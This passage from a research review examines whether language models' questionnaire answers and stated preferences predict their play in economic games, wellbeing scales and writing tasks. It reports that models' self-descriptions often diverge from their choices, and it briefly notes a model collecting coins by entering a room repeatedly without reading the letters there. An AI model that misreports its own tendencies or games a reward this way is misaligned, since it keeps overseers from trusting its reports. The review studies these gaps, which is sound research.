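| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% | Joint 12 | 85% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 19 | 71% | Joint 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 57% | 23 | 48% | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 24 | 63% | Joint 17 |

GPT-4o's self-rating is almost exactly right, but ranking the models by self-rating places it too low because most of the others overrate themselves more. GPT-OSS-120B's self-rating is nine points too high, but its rank is correct. Grok 4 Fast's self-rating is also too high, and its rank is far too high.

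Subtracting 11.9 points from every self-rating still leaves a typical error of 11.0 points in predicting a model's choices. Guessing the average of 65.6% for every model gives a typical error of only 8.8 points. The self-ratings do contain some information, since the best straight-line forecast from them would reduce the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but that line is fitted to the same 24 models.

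It's also unclear whether the models overrated themselves. One statement says that the model generally leans towards options that help others more. A model that does so two-thirds of the time could truthfully answer 7, which counts as 100%. Agreement bias may also have raised the self-ratings, because only three of the 15 statements are reversed. A model that answered 7 to everything would score 80%, slightly more than the actual average. Agreement bias can't be the whole explanation, since 13 of the models scored above 80% and so must have answered below 7 on at least one reversed statement. Andric recommends that future studies ask models to predict their own behaviour, which would put both measures on the same scale. One such question would be "In what share of these choices will you pick the option that helps others?"

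The study has other limits as a test of economic games. Andric asked the models to advise a friend, so they never gave up anything of their own, even hypothetically. The questionnaire is also largely about advice, which may have made the correlation higher than it would be for a game that the model plays itself. Only a few of the scenarios resemble a dictator game, and none has a partner who can respond. Each scenario counts for about six percentage points and the standard deviation between models was 8.8 points, so a typical difference between models is only one or two scenarios. Repeating each scenario three times adds little because Andric set the temperature to 0.1, which makes a model's answers nearly identical each time.

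Some of these models also appear in Affonso's study of the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4.1 Mini rated itself as 89% altruistic and cooperated 39% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini rated itself at 77% and cooperated 6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 rated itself lower, at 73%, but cooperated about 70% of the time. Three models tested with different prompts can't establish a pattern, but they show that a model can score high on this scale and still defect almost every time.

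### Predicting how a character will play the trust game

A model can also state in advance how a character will behave and then play that character. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Each model was given 50 personas specifying details such as age, education, political views and randomly assigned Big Five traits. The model played each persona in the sender's role, with $10.

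The researchers separately asked the model how these attributes affect trust. For example, it might rank age groups from the most to the least trusting. They also ranked the same groups by the amounts the model had sent when role-playing them. For each of nine attributes, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The table gives the median correlation for three ways of asking.

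| What the model stated | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups trust others more, without mention of the game | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| The same, after reading the rules of the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars each group would send | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Telling the models about the game didn't improve their predictions. This and Llama 3.1 8B's result when asked for dollar amounts seem to contradict the principle of matching the question to the act, but the correlations are too coarse to test it well. For a yes-or-no attribute such as US citizenship, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a random guess is right half the time. With fifty personas, each group is also small. If education hardly affects how much a model sends, chance will decide the order of the education groups, and a model can't reliably predict it.

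The models' predictions and choices agreed most clearly on openness. All three models ranked its levels in the same order as the amounts they later sent, however the researchers asked. But when the models stated dollar amounts, they overstated by 54 to 56 percentage points how much of the variation in amounts openness explained. A model can therefore correctly predict which characters it will play as more trusting and still greatly misjudge how much more they will send.

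Adding a model's own predictions to the game prompt raised the median correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma 2 27B. When Mannekote and colleagues gave the models altered predictions instead, the correlation between those predictions and the amounts sent was between −0.14 and 0.40, so even predictions included in the prompt did not reliably indicate how a model would play.

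The researchers also asked the models to play one persona and forecast how much they would send, in each of up to six rounds, to a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. In most cases, the forecasts were less accurate for later rounds, although the models knew exactly how the partner would behave.

These predictions describe people rather than the model itself, so they are not self-reports in the usual sense. A model could be right that older people are more trusting and still portray an older person badly. But the study does test whether a model's predictions match its own choices in the same game, and it finds that they often don't. It tested only three older models, and it suggests that models trained to reason might do better.

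### What models expect of their partners

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects may be selfish or may expect the partner to defect. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* helps separate these explanations. Before each of 20 rounds, the researchers asked the model how likely its partner was to cooperate, on a scale from −50 to 50. The partner was a program that the prompt described as a person. It had a good, bad or unknown reputation, played generously or extortionately, and showed a face whose expressions suggested cooperative intentions, competitive intentions or neither.

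The models without reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) mostly chose in line with their expectations. In the last round against a generous partner with a bad reputation and a competitive face, for example, GPT-4o rated the likelihood of cooperation at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cooperated in 2 of 39 games. When the partner had a good reputation and a cooperative face, it rated the likelihood at 1.00 and always cooperated.

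The newer reasoning models followed their expectations less closely. Leaving aside variation due to other factors, the partner's facial expressions explained about 10% of the variation in these models' expectations but only 0.3% of the variation in their choices. The differences were largest in the last round against generous partners. The figures below are averages over the nine combinations of reputation and facial expression.

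| Model | Stated likelihood that the partner would cooperate | Games in which the model cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.70 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (reasoning) | 0.89 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 0.79 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 0.53 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of these games. When the partner had a good reputation and a cooperative face, it defected even though it put the probability that the partner would cooperate at 0.88, so the risk of cooperating alone can't explain its choice. A trust questionnaire might have recorded this belief correctly and still led an observer to expect GPT-5.2 to cooperate.

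Knowing a player's expectations also makes its choice more informative. In this game, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. These payoffs give the same threshold for the weight on the partner's payoff as the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, (1 + p)/(4 − p). GPT-5.2's lowest expectation in the nine combinations was 0.16, which gives a threshold of 0.30. It defected even there, so its weight must be below 0.30 if this simple account is right.

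Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated when it expected its partner to cooperate with probability 0.98. Concern for the other player would explain this only if it had a weight of at least 0.66. But a player with that weight should cooperate whatever it expects the partner to do, and the reasoning models generally defected in the last round against extortionate partners. Claude's choices look more like reciprocity than a fixed concern for the other player. A statement that it returns cooperation would therefore describe them better than a general statement that it cares about others.

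The researchers asked for the expectation just before the choice, in the same conversation, so the question may have affected play. They also ran only ten games per combination for each reasoning model.

People's announcements can also be poor guides to their choices. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) records what people told AI agents about their own next move in a game where they could cooperate or defect. Of the moves they announced, 96% were cooperative, but they defected after 27.6% of those cooperative announcements. Because nearly all the announcements promised cooperation, they did little to show who would cooperate. However, these people were speaking to the other player, so they had a reason to mislead that a model answering a researcher's private question may not have.

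### The missing test of social connection

Searches of AI preprints found no study that gives models a scale of connectedness, belonging, loneliness or closeness and then has them play economic games. Such a study may exist elsewhere, for example in a psychology journal, but for now any claim that a model's reported social connection predicts its cooperation is an inference from other evidence.

Other studies involving AI have used these scales to measure people rather than models. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) gives people with AI companions a version of the overlapping circles, a short loneliness scale and a measure of social connection. In *Behavioral Indicators of Loneliness* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to guess each student's answers to the UCLA Loneliness Scale from summaries of their smartphone use.

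A third study, *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), had models play the trust game as simulated Democrats and Republicans, and compared how much they sent to members of their own party and of the other party. Party membership is a form of belonging, but the researchers assigned it in the prompt and did not ask the models how strongly they felt they belonged. The study therefore can't show whether such a report would predict the amounts sent.

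### A wellbeing scale that includes relationships

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave models the nearest thing to a social connection scale, an adapted version of psychologist Carol Ryff's 42-item wellbeing questionnaire. It covers positive relations with others, autonomy, control over one's surroundings, personal growth, purpose in life and self-acceptance. They released all the models' answers, but their paper reports only total scores, not separate results for the relationship items. The totals show how much such answers can depend on details of the prompt.

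The models were Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B. Most others were unusable because many commercial models refused to answer the test questions 80% to 100% of the time. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation and repeated the whole questionnaire 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. They then added instructions or text that should not affect how the model rates its own wellbeing. Total scores can range from 42 to 294, with higher scores indicating greater wellbeing.

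| Addition to the prompt | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178 | 170 | 210 | 161 |
| Put the answer in a code block | 204 | 191 | 213 | 165 |
| End each sentence with a mathematical symbol | 194 | 172 | 194 | 173 |
| Put a flower emoji after every word | 199 | 175 | Too many refusals | 183 |
| First rate a fictional conversation for publication | 199 | 202 | 253 | 167 |
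| Assume a dislike of cats | 195 | 198 | 236 | 155 |

Each model's total score had a standard deviation of only 4 to 9 points when the same prompt was repeated, but changing the prompt could change the score much more. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its score by 26 points, more than five times its standard deviation. Sonnet 3.7's score rose by 43 points after it rated a conversation between two people who admit to feeling insecure. A researcher who used only one wording would therefore have thought the scores more reliable than they were.

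The additions also changed the order of the models. Sonnet 3.7 stayed at or very near the top, but Sonnet 4 scored below Opus 4 with the plain prompt and above it after the fictional conversation. Adding the flower emojis moved Hermes 3 from last place to above Sonnet 4. If a connection scale behaved like this, it could rank models correctly for one prompt at best, and no study could find a relation between its scores and game choices that held for every prompt.

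Tagliabue and Dung point out that the answers remained coherent under each version of the prompt, and suggest that this may require some stable internal reference point. However, they mainly tested coherence by checking that a model's answers about the same aspect of wellbeing didn't vary too widely once the reversed items were rescored. A model that always answered "neither agree nor disagree" would pass easily. Half the items are reversed, so a model that gave this or any other single answer to every item would score 168 in total. With the plain prompt, three of the four models scored within 10 points of that.

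### Stated interests and visits to rooms

Tagliabue and Dung's other experiment is more favourable to self-reports. They asked each of the three Claude models 300 times what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7 mentioned topics such as AI and creativity. They then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, and those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. After a tour, the model could go where it liked. A model with no preference would take 25% of its letters from each room.

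| Condition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 42% | 55% | 26% |
| Favourite room cost 20 coins to enter, criticism 2 | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Favourite room paid 2 coins for entry, criticism 20 | 33% | 25% | 19% |

The figures are the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room over ten sessions. When entry was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly preferred the topics they had named. Sonnet 3.7 did not, though it had named its interests just as readily.

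Tagliabue and Dung argue that the shares in the second row still show a strong preference, because the favourite room cost ten times as much as the cheapest. But each model had 200 coins to spend and usually finished with more than 100, so the price hardly limited its choices. Rewards had a larger effect on some models. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins, largely by going in and out of the room with the critical letters, often without reading anything there.

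The experiment supports matching the question to the act. A model's statement that it would like to discuss consciousness concerns almost the same act as choosing to read about it. In two of three models, the statement was a useful guide to the choice until coins were involved. An economic game always offers something like coins, so a preference that a model states when nothing is at stake may not hold in one. Neither experiment included a partner whose payoff depended on the model. Only three models were in both experiments, too few to test whether wellbeing scores predict choices.

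### What a connection item could measure

One of Ryff's statements is about enjoying personal conversations with family and friends. Tagliabue and Dung replaced it with a statement about valuing "mutual and thoughtful exchanges with others". The new version makes sense for a model, but it no longer concerns relationships that the respondent has, so a lonely person could agree with it completely. It is closer to affiliation, the desire for warm relations, which has a correlation of only 0.07 with people's prosocial choices in games.

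A model could also answer an item about connection based on its habits. For example, it might rate "I feel close to the people I talk to" according to how warmly it usually writes to users. Researchers could check that answer against transcripts, as Contreras did with other tendencies. Such a score might predict a warm tone in messages to a partner but not how the model divides money.

The answer may also reflect training. A developer that doesn't want users to get attached to its chatbot might train it to deny feeling close to anyone, while a company selling AI companions might train its model to say that it does feel close to people. The two models could still make identical choices in the games.

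A model's report of how close it feels to a particular partner may just summarise the game so far. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, the report could predict the model's next move quite well, but so could the record of those rounds.

None of this requires deciding whether models have feelings. A score can predict choices even if it doesn't measure connection. In the experiment by Glaeser and colleagues, for example, answers about trusting other people seemed to measure trustworthiness rather than trust. But if researchers call the score "social connection", they also need evidence that it relates to choices as connection should, for instance by predicting play with a familiar partner better than play with a stranger.

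### A study that would settle the question

The questionnaire would need equal numbers of statements about closeness and distance. The statements would be written for models, with no wording copied from published scales. Researchers would present each statement in several versions and formats, including harmless additions like those in the wellbeing study, and drop the scale if the models' ranking changed between versions. They would also record refusals, since models that refuse to discuss connection may play differently from those that answer.

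Each model would then play in new conversations, with the same reasoning setting as in the questionnaire. The researchers would say in advance which answer should predict which choice:

| Self-report | Choice it should predict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to people in general | Giving to a stranger in the dictator game | The stranger can't respond, so only concern for them or a norm of sharing should matter |
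| Closeness to this partner | Giving to this partner, and hunting stag with them | Closeness may increase both concern and confidence |
| Expected behaviour of this partner | Hunting stag, and sending in the trust game | Both pay off only if the partner does their part |
| Intention to return a stated share | The share returned in the trust game | The question and the act are the same |

The materials for *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), a study of people, are a useful template. They include a ten-round public goods game, a single prisoner's dilemma, and questions about what the partner will do, what others will contribute, and how appropriate different contributions are. Participants also rate trust and their group's cohesion, but they do so in a survey after the games, so their ratings may reflect how the games went. A study testing whether these ratings predict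 choices would have to collect them before the games.

The analysis should test whether adding the connection score improves predictions based on simpler measures, namely an altruism scale and a few choices from other games. The researchers should also repeat the comparison leaving out each developer's models in turn. They should run part of the study with the questionnaire and the games in the same conversation, to see whether any relation between answers and choices appears only in that setting.

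Even a careful study could answer the question only if the relation is fairly strong. With 50 models and an observed correlation of 0.40, the 95% interval would run from 0.14 to 0.61, enough to show that the score has some predictive value. If connection predicted models' choices in the games only as well as affiliation predicts people's, researchers would need about 1,600 unrelated models for an 80% chance of detecting the relation.

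## Preferences shown in isolated choices compared with play in social dilemmas

Researchers can infer a model's preferences from small choices instead of a questionnaire. For example, a model gives some information about its values when it chooses $5 each over $8 for itself and $2 for a stranger. Researchers can vary the amounts over many such choices to estimate how much weight the model puts on the stranger's payoff, then test whether that weight predicts what the model does in a game. In people, such choices predict play better than self-descriptions do, as the results for social value orientation showed.

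### Estimating dislike of inequality

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, estimated such a preference for ten models that anyone can download and run. In their version of the dictator game, the model offers another player a share p of a pot. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so it has nothing to fear from a refusal. The researchers explained the offers with a formula adapted from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

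value of offering p = (1 − p) − α × max(1 − 2p, 0) − β × max(2p − 1, 0)

Here 1 − p is the share the model keeps, α is its aversion to having more than the other player, and β is its aversion to having less. Offering another 1% of the pot reduces the model's share by 1 percentage point and narrows the gap by 2 points. The model should therefore offer an even split if α is above 0.5 and nothing if α is below 0.5.

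Eight of the nine models with estimates had an α between 1.5 and 3.7, after conversion from the logarithms in the paper. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17. Gemma 3 offered nothing every time, which left no variation from which to estimate α. For people, Cook and colleagues cite averages of about 0.42 for α and 0.49 for β. (Economists usually use these two letters the other way round, so the human figures may be swapped, but both are below 0.5.)

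By this measure, most of these models dislike inequality much more than people do. Their offers also barely changed with the size of the pot, which the researchers take as a sign of consistent preferences. But several models' offers changed a lot depending on the role the prompt gave them. The table gives estimates for prompts that didn't ask for reasons.

| Model | Estimated α | Offer when advising "Player A" | Offer when addressed directly as a player | Offer when told to act as "Player A" |
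|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 2% | 20% | 2% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models advised the player to keep almost everything, but were much more generous when they were the player. The advice models gave in Andric's altruism study may therefore be a poor guide to how they would divide their own money.

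The models' explanations raise another doubt. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was partly that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3's explanation for a minimal offer was that the other player would probably take something rather than nothing. Both reasons belong to the ultimatum game, where the proposer loses the money if the other player refuses. A model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, but if Phi 4 did offer more to avoid a refusal, the formula mistakes a misunderstanding of the rules for a dislike of inequality.

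### A utility function for several motives

A dictator game tests few motives at once, but a social dilemma can set a player's own earnings against the partner's earnings, equality and other goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences inferred from isolated choices predict play when these motives conflict. The study used three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

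The models first chose from 220 small menus, grouped into 15 instruments. Ten instruments came from earlier research, including the standard measure of social value orientation, and the researchers designed the other five. Some menus offered different ways to split tokens between the model and a passive recipient. Others offered a choice between tokens for the model and money for an environmental cause.

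The models also played three social dilemmas with one partner, for one to five rounds, with ten new tokens per round.

| Game | What the player decides | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | How many tokens to contribute | Each token costs the giver more than it returns to them, but benefits the partner |
| Collective-risk dilemma | How many tokens to contribute | If the two players contribute too little between them, they may lose some of what they kept |
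| Common-pool resource dilemma | How much effort to spend extracting a shared resource | Heavy extraction lowers the return for both players and can destroy the resource |

Choices in all three games also changed an environmental score that never added to anyone's earnings. The partner was a program, and the prompt gave its rule, such as contributing a fixed amount or copying the model's last move. The model therefore didn't have to guess what the partner would do, which removes the main difficulty in interpreting a single move in a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers wrote 500 scenarios for each game and repeated 100 of them ten times. They ran these games with each model, both without a persona (the control condition) and with each of 24 persona prompts, for about 315,000 games in total.

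They assumed that a player values an outcome as follows, where X is the player's own earnings, Y the partner's earnings and E the environmental score:

U = {m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE} / 10

The weight m measures the importance of money, and a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's money. A player with a = 0 cares only about their own earnings, one with a = 1 only about the partner's, and one with a = 0.5 about the total. The weight q measures dislike of a gap between the two players (a negative q means the player likes a gap), and e measures concern for the environment. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1, so they show relative priorities.

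In an invented public goods game, suppose that each contributed token returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. (In the experiment, both returns ranged from 0.525 to 0.975.) Contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 and gains the partner 0.8. For a player who values only the two players' earnings, it is worthwhile when

0.8a > 0.6(1 − a)

which means that a must be above 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. A player with a = 0.5 should contribute all ten tokens, and a player with a = 0.4 should contribute none.

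Other motives can produce the same choice. A player with a = 0 who is well ahead may contribute because each token narrows the gap by 1.4. If the player gives no weight to the environment, contributing is worthwhile when q is above 0.3. When the same player is behind, each token widens the gap, so they should contribute nothing. The researchers therefore varied the players' starting money to help separate dislike of inequality from concern for the partner. In some public goods scenarios they also made contributions harm the environment, so that concern for the partner was a reason to contribute and environmental concern was a reason not to.

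### How planning, habit and error hide a preference

A player may value the partner's earnings and still choose badly. The statistical model that Abels and colleagues fitted to the choices allows for players who plan only to a limited extent, give less weight to later rounds, repeat their last move, or choose at random. It also allows for a general imprecision that makes small mistakes more likely than large ones.

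Planning affects a player's choices when the partner reacts to them. Suppose the partner in the invented game will copy the player's contribution in the next round. A token contributed now costs the player 0.6 but makes the partner contribute another token later, which returns 0.8 to the player. Both gain 0.2 overall. Anyone who plans ahead and values only money should therefore contribute, however selfish they are. A player who looks only at the current round will contribute only if a is above 0.43. Contributing before the last round may therefore show foresight rather than concern for the partner. If a player doesn't contribute before the last round, an observer who assumes perfect planning will find no value of a that explains the choice.

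To represent imprecision, the researchers assumed that the probability of an action rises with its value:

probability of action x ∝ exp(precision × value of x)

In the last round of the invented game, a completely selfish player with a precision of 5 contributes 2.4 tokens on average, because small contributions reduce its payoff only slightly. A player with a precision of 20 and a = 0.32 is exactly as likely as the selfish player to contribute each possible amount, so repeating this game can't distinguish them. But if the partner's return per token rises from 0.8 to 1.2, the selfish player still contributes 2.4 on average, while the other player's average rises to 4.6. Changing the payoffs can therefore reveal the value of the weight a.

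Habit can hide the weight in a similar way. A selfish player with a precision of 20 has less than a 0.2% chance of contributing five tokens in the last round. The chance rises to about 20% if the player contributed five tokens in the previous round and has a strong tendency to repeat moves (a bonus of 5 in the exponent). An observer who ignores this habit may mistake it for generosity.

Abels and colleagues estimated the preferences and these sources of error together, then predicted choices in held-out scenarios. This worked better than assuming that a model had exactly the preferences its persona described, even when they fitted the errors separately, and better than fitting the preferences while assuming nearly perfect play. They acknowledge that the preference and error parameters can still substitute for each other, so a fitted value of *a* depends on their assumptions about error.

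### What the isolated choices predicted

Without a persona, all three models looked much more generous in the menus than in the games. In the menus, they weighted the recipient's money about as much as their own, so a was close to 0.5. In every game, a was close to zero. Given the threshold in the invented game, a model with the value of a from the menus would contribute everything, while one with the value inferred from play would contribute nothing.

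Concern for the environment was also much higher in the menus. In the games it varied, staying close to zero for all three models in the common-pool resource dilemma but higher in the collective-risk dilemma. Dislike of inequality was close to zero in both settings. This may seem to contradict the strong dislike of inequality that Cook and colleagues found, but their formula has no separate term for the other player's earnings. In an ordinary dictator game, a model with a = 0.5 and only a slight dislike of inequality would also choose an even split, and their formula would attribute it entirely to dislike of inequality. (The two studies also tested different models.)

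To check whether the gap affected behaviour, Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the menus to predict choices in the last round of each game. All three models kept more for themselves than predicted in all three games. Poor planning can't explain this, because the last round leaves no future to plan for. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, and smaller for Gemma.

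The partner often did well in the other two games, but not necessarily because the model was generous. Contributing enough to prevent a collective loss can protect both players, and extracting less from an overcrowded resource can raise both players' earnings. The partner's earnings alone would therefore overstate the models' generosity.

### What persona prompts changed

Each persona prompt described in words how much the model should care about its own earnings, the partner's earnings, equality and the environment. For example, one told the model to care only about other people's earnings, and another told it to prefer the largest possible gap in earnings. The researchers knew which weights each description stood for, so they could compare those with the weights they inferred. The table gives averages over the three models and, for play, over the three games as well.

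| Weight the persona described | Inferred from games | Inferred from menus |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share, a = 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share, a = 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Dislike of inequality, q = 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Liking for inequality, q = −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Money, m = 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money, m = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money, m = 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The models followed extreme instructions more closely than moderate ones. In the games, their choices barely differed between descriptions that put a third of the weight on money and those that put half. The correlation between described and inferred weights was 0.83 in the menus and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games, but many of the descriptions were extreme, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Of the models, Gemma followed the descriptions best in the games (0.92) and worst in the menus (0.79), so a model that follows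 descriptions closely in one setting may follow them less closely in another.

The same persona could also work in one game and partly fail in another. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the inferred weight should have been 1. The weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool resource dilemma.

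### Why one game predicted another better

The researchers then used the parameters fitted in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with a benchmark that used the persona's intended preferences and assumed nearly perfect play. The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the benchmark. They were slightly less accurate for Qwen when predicting the common-pool resource dilemma, and for Muse when predicting the public goods game from the common-pool resource dilemma.

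Play in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games. That dilemma resembles the public goods game because contributing has an immediate cost, and the common-pool resource dilemma because restraint can prevent a shared loss. Gemma's choices were generally the easiest to predict and Muse's the hardest.

The transferred parameters also gave more probability than the benchmark to the choices the models made, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the benchmark put nearly all its probability on one choice each time and was penalized heavily whenever a model chose differently. Predictions of the resulting payoffs and environmental scores were less consistent. For all three models, parameters from the common-pool resource dilemma predicted these outcomes in the public goods game less accurately than the benchmark did.

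Abels and colleagues also compared how well different sources tracked preferences across the personas. For the weights on money and the environment, another game generally gave better estimates than the menus. For the partner's share a, which matters most to cooperation, the menus did about as well as another game for Gemma and Qwen. The menus could therefore show which personas would make a model more generous, even though they greatly overestimated how generous it would be without a persona.

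Parameters from one game were useful in another, which shows that persona-prompted models have some tendencies that carry over, even though models' cooperation can vary widely from game to game. This is weaker evidence that unprompted models have preferences, because the same persona instruction appeared in both games and could have produced the consistency by itself. The control condition is more relevant to that question. In that condition, each model gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings in all three games and about half in the menus, which suggests a consistent tendency within each kind of task but not across both.

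The experiment can't identify what causes the difference. The recipient was passive in the menus, while the partner in the games also received tokens and made choices. The games also involved more goals and described the choice as a contribution to a community. Some of the menus came from published tests of fairness, which the models may have recognised. A researcher could test part of this by presenting the last round of a public goods game as a plain menu of payoffs. If a model then became generous, the description or format of the game would explain the gap. If it stayed selfish, the payoffs themselves would more likely be the cause.

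Abels and colleagues tested three mid-sized models, used only one wording for each game and persona, and paired the models with partners that followed announced rules. Their results may not hold when a model has to guess how a partner will respond.

### Whether preferred outcomes make models work harder

A model can also make highly consistent choices that don't affect what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeatedly asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which of two outcomes they preferred. Most outcomes involved saving the lives of a certain number of people from a given country or religion, or animals of a given species, and the rest were political policies.

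The researchers used these choices to give each outcome a utility score, so that a larger difference between two scores meant a higher probability of choosing the outcome with the higher score. The scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used to calculate them, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

They then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which of the two texts was better without seeing the outcomes. The table shows the results, excluding ties, along with three comparisons that used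 the same tasks.

| First version compared with second | First version judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong instruction to make an effort, or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

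The preferred outcome had no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while telling the model to make an effort clearly helped in 25. The upper limit of 53.6% rules out an average effect as large as that of calling the model "world-class". Outcomes with higher utility scores were no more effective, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes don't show that those outcomes motivate a model.

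One objection is that effort is a poor test of preference. Developers train models to do good work whatever the reason for it, so a model might have a preference without writing better to satisfy it. The response to the effort instruction shows that the models could do better, but not that they were holding back. The instruction may have changed the kind of text they inferred the user wanted. It made essays 17 words longer on average and failure reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A prompt about saving pandas instead of cockroaches gives no similar indication of how long an essay should be.

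The models may have written no better for preferred outcomes because the less preferred ones were often good too. Someone who would rather save 1,000 people than 60 pandas might write equally well for either cause. This can't fully explain the result, because the models also wrote no better for preferred outcomes than for a competition with no stated outcome. They may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But they did worse work when similar prompts described harmful outcomes, so they did not ignore the stated consequences entirely. That reaction could come from training to avoid helping with harmful projects rather than from a general tendency to work towards what they prefer.

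The objection is therefore a good reason not to apply the result directly to economic games. In a dictator game, a model that prefers its partner to do well can give more without trying harder. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In the experiment by Tagliabue and Dung, two of three Claude models also spent more time on topics they had said they liked. Preferences seem more likely to predict behaviour when the behaviour is a choice between similar options. The study by Abels and colleagues is a closer test of cooperation, and even there the isolated choices gave a misleading picture of the unprompted models.

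### Whether models can describe their revealed preferences

A researcher can also fit preferences to a model's decisions and then ask the model to describe them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnosis rather than economic games. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with either a lot of reasoning or very little. For each patient, each model estimated the probability of an illness such as diabetes. In a separate prompt, it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

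These answers show how the model weighs different mistakes. If missing an illness is r times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, the model should diagnose the illness when its probability is above 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 20% when r = 4 and 10% when r = 9. A model that rules out the illness in a patient with a 15% risk is therefore behaving as if r were below about 5.7, whatever it says about the importance of missed illnesses. The researchers used each model's decisions to estimate r and the penalty it placed on deferring, then asked the model to state both. The table shows how often each set of values, combined with the model's own probabilities, led to the decision it had made.

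| Model | Costs stated for the illness in general | Costs stated for a specific patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the decisions, so the preferences GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than chance. The models often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking about a specific patient made their answers more accurate in two cases but not in the others.

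The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers seem to have scored them on the same decisions they used to estimate them. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes a high score easy to reach. For Llama, the fitted costs scored barely better than the stated ones.

The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues included the models' own earlier probability estimates in the prompt, the models deferred less often, and the fitted costs matched 85% to 100% of their decisions. When they told a model which costs to use, its decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

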